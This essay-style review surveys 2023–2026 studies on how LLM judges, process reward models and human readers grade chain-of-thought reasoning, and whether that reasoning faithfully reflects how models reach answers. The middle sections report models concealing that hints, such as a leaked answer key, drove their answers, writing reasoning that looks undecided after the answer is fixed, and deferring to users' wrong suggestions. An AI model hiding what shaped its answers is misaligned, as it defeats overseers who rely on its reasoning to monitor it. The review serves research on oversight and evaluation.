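Clinicians can tell some chains-of-thought from others. Liu, Long and colleagues, in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), gave 200 fertility cases to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted it with no examples of good reasoning, with five examples chosen at random, or with six chosen for their depth and variety. Senior clinicians, who didn't know which prompt had produced each chain-of-thought, scored them on logical clarity, use of key information, and a combined criterion of plausibility and clinical accuracy. The carefully chosen examples led to significantly higher scores on all three criteria, while the random examples were no better than none. GPT-4o graded the same texts, but its scores didn't reflect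 the differences the clinicians found.

But Liu and colleagues had also given DeepSeek-R1 the diagnosis and treatment plan that the hospital's experts chose for each patient, and asked it to write reasoning that led to them. Every chain-of-thought for a patient was supposed to reach the same expert conclusion, so the clinicians' scores could only reflect how well the text supported that conclusion. The study therefore didn't test whether clinicians would prefer a persuasive argument for the wrong treatment over a clumsy argument for the right one.

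## Are AI graders misled by plausible reasoning?

The tournament raters and physicians read each rationale themselves, but language models now do much of this grading. An LLM judge generates a grade the same way it generates any other text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and outputs one, such as "correct" or "7", as the grade. Some judges write out their own reasoning first. The others grade after a single pass through the text, with no room to rework the problem.

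A process reward model scores a solution step by step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. One reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs the probability that the newest step is correct. The other writes a verdict on each step. Software then combines the step scores into a score for the whole solution.

LLM judges and process reward models normally don't have the correct answer to compare with, so either could accept a wrong solution because it resembles the right ones in its training data.

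### Judges that see the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether judges do better when they can read a model's reasoning. They took 500 questions from each of four collections, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Several models, including the small Qwen3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote a chain-of-thought and an answer to each question. Up to ten judges then saw the answer either alone or with its reasoning. They had to reply with one word, "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if they weren't.

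The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that five of the judges accepted on Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answer alone | With Qwen3-8B's reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer alone | With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
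| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The two small judges accepted many more wrong answers once they could read the reasoning, whichever model had written it. One question was who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a coherent explanation of how a fan came to appear in the video. Weak judges accepted the name it gave, which was wrong.

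Qwen3-8B's reasoning did not mislead the three stronger judges in this way, but DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled them badly. GPT-4o correctly judged 88% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers when it saw only the answer, but 52% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks well structured and plausible even when its answer is wrong. All three judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but the models that write the reasoning have also improved.

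To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about the boiling point of water. GPT-4o accepted 49% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39% when the extra sentences came at the end, and 18% when they came at the start. About 45% of the answers were correct, so with the sentences at the start GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the correct ones. The extra sentences were no evidence against the answers, because the researchers had added them, though rambling may be a fair sign of unreliability when it is the writer's own.

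On easy mathematics problems, reading the reasoning seemed to make weak judges better. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, rose from 75% to 95%. But 94% of those answers were correct, and with the reasoning the judge accepted 99% of them all. Tu and colleagues also put together a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems. On that set, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 80% to 56% when it saw the reasoning.

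### A looser standard or weaker discrimination?

A judge can come to accept more wrong answers in two ways. It may accept answers of every kind more readily, or it may become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Suppose that right answers look more correct to the judge on average than wrong ones do, but that the two groups overlap, and that the judge accepts everything above some cutoff. Two numbers then describe its behavior:

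d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, discriminability, is the distance between the two groups, and it is 0 for a judge that guesses. The second, the criterion c, measures how strict the cutoff is, with a lower c meaning that the judge accepts more readily.

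*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 14 judges that can read images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The judges saw each answer alone and with explanations by GPT-5.4 mini, including its original chain-of-thought, a plain justification written afterwards, and arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques.

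| Averages for 14 judges | Answer alone | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Discriminability (d′) from these averages | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Criterion (c) from these averages | −0.46 | −0.88 |

Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the criterion and discriminability separately for each judge. The criterion moved toward acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges, while average discriminability did not clearly change. Because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

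GPT-5.4 mini had written an explanation for every answer, so having one was no evidence that an answer was right. The effect on the judges depended on whether the text supported the particular answer. Generic text with no details about the question made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Even when judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time with generic text.

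Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. On a set of easy questions that the judges got right 93% of the time, they rejected 77% of deliberately wrong answers when these came with persuasive arguments, down from 84%. Asking judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, increased rejection of wrong answers on average, but the results varied widely. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 23 percentage points for one judge and lowered it by one point for another.

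Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions about locating objects, so its resistance may not be general. GPT-5.4 behaved more like the rest, rejecting 35% of wrong answers without an explanation and 27% with a chain-of-thought.

If every solution comes with reasoning and the judge becomes equally lenient toward all of them, its scores will be too high, but the best solution will still rank first. If the judge can no longer tell right solutions from wrong ones, it will also choose wrong solutions.

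The same formulas give a more worrying picture when applied to Tu and colleagues' results. When the judges read DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, GPT-4o's discriminability fell from 2.50 to 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.59 to 0.42. These judges had been good at recognizing wrong answers and lost most of that ability. Cai and colleagues' judges started at only about 0.5 on the main test, so their discriminability had much less room to fall.

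The formulas also change how to interpret the strong judges' success with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use such reasoning as evidence. On Natural Questions, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 44% of the right answers with the reasoning, up from 9% without it, and its discriminability fell from 1.88 to 1.59. Its verdicts were right more often mainly because it had become stricter on a set where over three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

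### Process reward models that accept too much

The way developers train a grader can also make it too lenient. Agrawal and colleagues tested graders on PRMBench, a set of solutions whose errors are known. The table includes GPT-4o, which judged individual steps, and PRISM, their retrained version of Qwen. The last column shows discriminability, calculated from their figures.

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | d′ |
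|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 1.18 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 79% | 0.90 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 49% | 0.99 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 26% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 1.16 |
| PRISM | 87% | 47% | 1.21 |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labeled steps, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A wrong solution often contains many sound steps before its first error. The usual training method applies a penalty of −ln(q) for each step, where q is the probability the model gave to the step's true label. A model that couldn't tell good steps from bad ones would get the lowest average penalty by giving every step a 73.1% chance of being correct. With a cutoff of 50%, it would accept them all.

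Over-crediting is therefore partly a base-rate effect. When the text of a step gives little evidence of whether it is correct, the grader relies on how often steps were correct in training. This is sometimes reasonable. The published figures imply that about 86% of the steps in PRMBench were correct, so a grader that accepted every step would have been right about as often as the Qwen model was, though it would have found no errors.

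Agrawal and colleagues made PRISM by training the Qwen model on pairs of steps that followed the same earlier steps, so that it would score the right one above the wrong one. They created more pairs by using later steps from a solution as examples of steps that come too soon. PRISM accepts far fewer wrong steps than the original model, but it also rejects 13% of right steps instead of 4%. Its discriminability in the table is almost the same, which suggests that it is mostly stricter at that cutoff. However, Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off over a range of cutoffs.

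False acceptances do particular harm when a grader chooses among many solutions. Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct, and a yes-or-no grader accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. If someone picks an accepted solution at random, the chance that it is correct approaches a fixed limit as the number of solutions grows:

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p at 30% and α at 50%, the limit is 46%, no matter how many solutions the model writes. Reducing α to 20% raises the limit to 68%. A grader that rejected some correct solutions but never accepted a wrong one would have no such limit, since it would eventually accept a correct one.

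Agrawal and colleagues describe the wrongly accepted steps as plausible, but they didn't measure or vary plausibility. Their results show that several graders accept too many wrong steps, but not that the most convincing errors are the most likely to be accepted. GenPRM-7B instead rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

### Can a judge's explanation reveal the problem?

Many LLM judges explain their verdicts, and a person could check those explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined whether the explanations depend on the text under review. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software.

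The researchers first showed the judges summaries with swapped labels, then corrected the labels. With a simple prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, although the summaries were the same. Labels also affected the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. Mistral-7B's wording leaned toward the label in about 43% of such cases, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

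Giving the judges criteria did not solve the problem. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the chance of a verdict in its favor rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the simple prompt, and by 9 to 14 points when the prompt asked about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judges did better when they had to quote passages as evidence for each criterion first, and then score from those notes alone. With this method, padding moved the verdicts by no more than 2 points, and the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were corrected. The study reports no confidence intervals and its judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

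### Do the models use base rates themselves?

A judge that ignored base rates in its own estimates would be unlikely to notice when someone else's reasoning left them out. The most recent experiment on whether models ignore base rates is in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. Jhang wrote 20 scenarios for the main experiment, each stating how accurate a test was, and set the base rate at 1%, 10% or 30%. If the test detects 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, the correct probabilities that a positive result is a real case are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%.

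Jhang measured how much the log-odds of a model's answer changed with the log-odds of the base rate. This slope is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who ignores the base rate. When the models answered directly, their slopes were close to 1 and their errors were very small. The average answers of 50% and 55% in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers give a slope of about 0.12.

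These models can clearly use a base rate when a problem states all the numbers. Small models, at least, do worse when the problem is written as a narrative. In a follow-up using such problems, GPT-4o-mini's direct estimates were off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 30. Each figure comes from only four problems, and Jhang did not test GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 this way.

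Some larger models also did worse on harder problems. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without a chain-of-thought. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84.

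One of the counterintuitive problems is a variation on the Monty Hall puzzle. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that only the contestant can recognize. The contestant wants the valuable sheep and picks a door. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. The sheep is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

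If the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If the contestant has picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the contestant already has the valuable sheep, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is right for the original puzzle. They apparently matched the problem to that puzzle instead of working through the probabilities.

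Avena and colleagues then added wrong suggestions to the counterintuitive problems and presented them as the user's opinion. A wrong answer alone reduced scores by 11% in relative terms, and a wrong answer with a flawed argument written by the researchers reduced them by 7%. When the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong, scores fell by 34%. Using a chain-of-thought did not clearly protect models from these errors. Deference to the user may explain part of the fall, but all three kinds of suggestion were presented as the user's opinion, and the model-written arguments reduced scores by far the most. This is direct evidence that plausible reasoning can lead models into errors about probability. However, the 20 problems cover many kinds of paradox, so the result isn't specific to base rates.

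Broader tests of bias are less informative because most used older models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that advanced large models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, compared with two for the earlier Gemini 1.0 Pro. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on problems with and without a feature that tends to bias people's judgment. The feature shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, and prompts intended to reduce the bias slightly reduced accuracy. These totals combine base-rate errors with others, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number.

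Even when a model uses a base rate correctly, it may not explain the calculation in the way that people find easiest to follow. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, gave reasoning models a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat denies this in 20% of those cases, and truthfully says the card is elsewhere in 90% of the rest. Out of 100 occasions, the cat would say "not next to me" 27 times, and the card would be next to it in 18 of them. The models tended to use symbolic calculation instead of counting cases like this, and used counts inconsistently even when Araya asked for them. Counts help people apply Bayes' rule, so a human grader may find a sound symbolic calculation harder to follow than one that uses counts, though the study tested only one problem.

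### Would these graders prefer a story to a base rate?

Evidence that plausible reasoning misleads AI graders doesn't show that they prefer stories, because a statistical argument can also be fluent and wrong, for example if it takes its base rate from the wrong comparison class. Among Cai and colleagues' 41 persuasion techniques, "Threats" had the highest rating for persuasive rhetoric and an information-dense style had the lowest, but both reduced the rejection of wrong answers by almost the same amount (15.2 and 14.4 percentage points). Across all the techniques, the rhetoric ratings didn't correlate with the size of the effect. The judges seem to have responded to specific support for an answer, whether or not it was dramatic.

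Jhang's results also don't show that an AI grader would mark down a story for omitting the base rate, because the problems supplied every number and so didn't test whether a model notices a missing one. GPT-4o could identify statistical reasoning in forecasters' rationales when Karvetski and colleagues asked about it by name, but a grader told only to assess quality may give such reasoning little weight.

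A grader may even penalize someone for using a base rate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imagine a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated which of them was the doctor, before and after learning that one had performed surgery, and their estimates were close to what Bayes' rule requires. In other experiments, though, the models rated the competence and morality of a person who had made the same kind of judgment, and they condemned that person more strongly than human participants did in an earlier study.

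This comes closest to testing how AI graders treat base rates, but it has two weaknesses for that purpose. The judgment concerned gender and occupation, so a model may object to the conclusion on social grounds that wouldn't apply to a forecast of the wheat harvest. The surgery problem also barely tests the use of a base rate, because in at least 99% of trials the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. On that assumption, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever share of doctors are men.

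None of these studies varies the use of base rates in a chain-of-thought, keeps everything else the same and measures the grade. The earlier example of a patient whose chance of having a condition is 15.5% in a general clinic and 79% in a specialist one would make a suitable experiment. Judges would grade three chains-of-thought of equal length, with the same number of facts about the patient:

| Chain-of-thought | In the general clinic | In the specialist clinic |
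|---|---|---|
| Causal story, ending at 80% | Badly wrong | Almost exactly right |
| Calculation from a 2% base rate, ending at 15.5% | Right | Badly wrong |
| Calculation from a 30% base rate, ending at 79% | Badly wrong | Right |

A judge that tracks accuracy would grade the story much lower in the general clinic than in the specialist one. If it gave the story about the same grade in both, it would be ignoring the base rate. To test whether it grades stories higher than calculations, researchers could compare the story with the calculation that starts from 30%, both in the general clinic. Both end at nearly the same wrong number, so a higher grade for the story would reflect the kind of reasoning. Half of the prompts would state the clinic's base rate and half would only describe the clinic, because a wrong figure is easy to catch when the right one is given. Researchers could also ask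 each judge for its own estimate beforehand, to see how much of the grade came from agreement with the conclusion.

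## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

The forecasters, physicians and LLM judges in these studies all graded a text, so their grades are evidence about a model's inference only if the text accurately describes what produced the answer. Suppose a model correctly puts the clinic patient's chance of having the condition at 15.5% and writes out Bayes' rule. If the calculation produced the answer, the model will probably also be right about a patient at the specialist clinic, where the base rate is 30%. If the model recalled the figure from a similar problem in its training data and wrote a calculation to match, it may well give 15.5% again. The two texts could be identical, in which case a grader would have to give them the same mark.

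Both models were accurate about the first patient, so comparing their answers with the correct one wouldn't distinguish them either. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from accuracy. Nobody can yet see everything a large model computes, so most tests of faithfulness change something, such as the question or the chain-of-thought, and check whether the answer changes too.

### Hidden hints

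In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing one answer to an authority figure. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Barez and colleagues note that when a feature pushed a model toward a wrong answer, the model still wrote a detailed argument for that answer.

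Yanda Chen and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 to measure how often this happens. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that favors a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain-of-thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches where it does. They reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

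Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint and the method of judging.

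| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to a keyword search backed by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

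The keyword search counted any matching phrase as an acknowledgment, whereas Sonnet judged whether the argument depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but Sonnet judged that the text based the answer on something else in almost half of the cases. A grader reading such a text would see the professor's opinion as a passing detail in an independent argument.

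DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests the rates differ because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader standard. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, which makes it hard to compare across studies.

Which text the grader sees also matters. A cruder keyword search found a reference to the hint in the models' thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final responses only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

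Asking models to disclose hints doesn't solve the problem. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials without being told to. That figure is not comparable with Young's, because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When the prompt told models to look for hints and report them, they reported a hint every time there was one, but they also reported hints on 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

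Across Young's 12 models, those that were more accurate on the questions without hints tended to have higher faithfulness rates, with a correlation of about .69. But this pattern among models doesn't carry over to individual answers. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so a model that followed one was wrong whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

### Medical answers and their readers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Adding a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer cut the models' accuracy from 87–91% to 13–26%. ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged this hint in their explanations, while Claude did in 51 of 100 cases. Acknowledging the hint made Claude's explanations more faithful, but its accuracy was about 20% either way.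 The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss the hint.

In a separate experiment, five physicians and ten lay readers rated the same models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum, on scales from 1 to 5. They did not know which model wrote each reply.

| Model | Physicians: medical accuracy | Lay readers: trustworthiness | Lay readers: ease of understanding |
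|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

Physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, but lay readers trusted all three models about equally and found the least accurate one easiest to understand. Within each model's 30 replies, the correlation between lay readers' trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was .47 for Gemini, .12 for Claude and .03 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT replies that physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for lay readers to understand, with a correlation of −.37. These correlations are uncertain because Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 of them, so about two would look statistically significant by chance.

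The study compares how accurate physicians found the replies with how plausible other readers found them, though it calls some of the physicians' scales measures of faithfulness. The two groups often disagreed.

### Changing the text

Hints test whether a chain-of-thought leaves out a known cause, while other tests measure whether the model uses the text at all. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these other tests in 2023, and Mehta (2026) lists them in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* They involve asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably didn't depend on it.

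Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by three small models and changed one step in each, for example by altering a number or asserting a wrong answer. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model could ignore the change, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models followed the changed step to a wrong answer.

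| Model | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On school mathematics, Gemma usually reached the right answer despite the altered numbers. The other problems had false statements instead, but this difference in the type of error doesn't explain the results, because Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time when Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems.

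DeepSeek's low rates may partly reflect training that encourages a model to check its work. A model that notices and corrects a wrong step is using its written reasoning, even though its answer doesn't change. Models can also correct an error without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues describe solutions where an intermediate step contains a mistake that is gone by the final answer. A careful grader would mark such a solution down for an error that didn't affect the answer.

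Jia and Mu point out that their test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether the text describes the model's computation. Gemma may have ignored the altered numbers because it had already solved the problem internally, perhaps by the method it had written down.

Tests that remove evidence from the question are even harder to interpret, because medical cases often repeat evidence. Afolabi and colleagues asked the three medical models to quote the phrases they relied on, then blacked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these deletions changed the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanations often didn't drive the predictions. But in the example they print, they black out "recurrent bacterial infections" in a case about a baby, and the next sentence still mentions hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair and the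 blood smear also remain, and both point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who had relied on the deleted phrase would still give the same answer.

### Resampling from each step

Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer can miss early steps that matter. If a plan leads to a calculation and the calculation gives the answer, a model forced to answer right after the plan will still fail. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each sentence and compared the resulting answers with those from runs in which the model wrote a different sentence at that point. On ten hard mathematics problems, forced answers made calculations look most important. This resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

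Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to measure how much each step matters and then tested whether a reader could tell. They define the advantage of a step as the change it makes in the probability of the final answer:

advantage = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

The final answer is the one the model originally gave, whether right or wrong. Du and colleagues estimated each probability by having the model continue 50 times, a method similar to Math-Shepherd's. They also calculated a version based on the correct answer, which measures how much a step contributes to accuracy.

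In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model stopped twice to check itself, first for an error in setting up the problem and then for an error in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look about equally important, only the second changed the probability of the final answer. It led the model to find a wrong sign in the position of point A, and raised the probability from about 52% to 94% (from 26 to 47 of the 50 continuations).

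Smaller changes are difficult to distinguish from chance. A probability near 50%, estimated from 50 continuations, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a solution can have hundreds of steps, so some will seem to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. In the main test, which used solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps qualified.

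An answer can depend on a step that has zero advantage. If a model is certain to carry out a calculation correctly, the probability of the final answer is already high before the calculation appears, so writing it out doesn't change that probability. Advantage identifies the steps where the outcome was still uncertain, and these can differ from the steps a proof needs.

The measure can also reveal the effect of a hint. Du and colleagues chose 100 accounts of people's behavior in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, then asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether the author was. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without a hint to 15% with a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the responses given with the hint, nothing the model wrote, including any mention of the hint, made a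 detectable difference to its verdict.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues asked four LLM judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of each step in written solutions. They scored the judges on how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. Because the labels came from a limited number of continuations, even perfectly accurate ratings couldn't get a perfect score. They estimated the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict labels from the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the main test set and a sixth on a separate mathematics competition.

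Training the same models for this task helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On the main test set, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those solutions, roughly half the ceiling. On solutions with a right answer, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, or 10% to 20% of the ceiling. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong solutions, compared with 8% to 16% in the right ones.

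Part of this gap may arise because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the insight that made a solution work. Either way, the text gives little help to a grader who wants to reward the step that led to a correct answer. This problem is separate from the leniency of process reward models, since a judge can verify that a step is correct without knowing whether it affected the answer.

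People may be poor at identifying which steps in a model's reasoning influenced its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) had 80 university graduates read reasoning about simple mathematics problems. For each marked sentence, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. However, the test measured changes in what the model wrote next, which may not affect the answer. In the paper's example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it only changes what the model brings up next, so readers who considered it unimportant to the solution may have been right.

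### Does the most useful reasoning make sense to people?

A model's written reasoning can improve its answers without showing how it reached them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. The person needs these words because nothing else survives the reset, but may do several calculations mentally and write only the result, or use private abbreviations. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand how the person solved the problem.

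If the text works this way, the reasoning that helps models most may not be the reasoning people find clearest. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested this by training four small models on questions about which events overlapped in time. They paired the correct answers with one of several kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original chains-of-thought, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or short correct derivations that a program extracted from the facts. R1's chains-of-thought led to the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the correct derivations were among the least helpful.

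The researchers then showed each kind of reasoning to a different group of 25 people, who rated on a five-point scale whether they could follow every step. R1's chains-of-thought scored lowest of the four kinds, at 3.46, and the correct derivations scored highest, at 4.84. Readers also rated R1's text lowest for agreement with the facts in the question and found it the most demanding to read. A grader with the same preferences would have chosen the derivations, and training on those would have produced less accurate models than training on R1's text.

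These results come from one dataset, and R1's chains-of-thought may have been more useful simply because they contained more material to learn from. The study also measured how much one model's text helps to train another, not whether R1's clearest chains-of-thought came with its most accurate answers or whether any of them were faithful. Readers did rate "faithfulness", but this meant only that the reasoning was consistent with the facts and had no gaps.

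### When the model needs its reasoning

The main reply to this evidence is that many of the tests use questions a model can answer without working through them. If a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, so the text will reflect at least part of what produced the answer. Du and colleagues cite earlier research by Scott Emmons and others for this view. Their own results fit it, since solutions to hard competition problems almost always had a consequential step, more often than solutions to school problems did. Gemma's tendency to follow altered steps on harder tasks also fits.

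Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer. They also interrupted the reasoning to force an answer, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had settled on one. On general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were usually correct from the beginning, long before the judging model could detect an answer in the text, which still read as though the model were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's three measures started near chance and rose together, so the text reflected the model's progress. GPT-OSS showed a smaller contrast between the two sets of questions.

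The model backtracked or expressed a sudden realization almost exclusively in responses where the probe detected a large change in the expected answer. A grader who treats these expressions as evidence of real uncertainty will often be right about the response as a whole, though the change didn't consistently happen at the same point in the text as these expressions.

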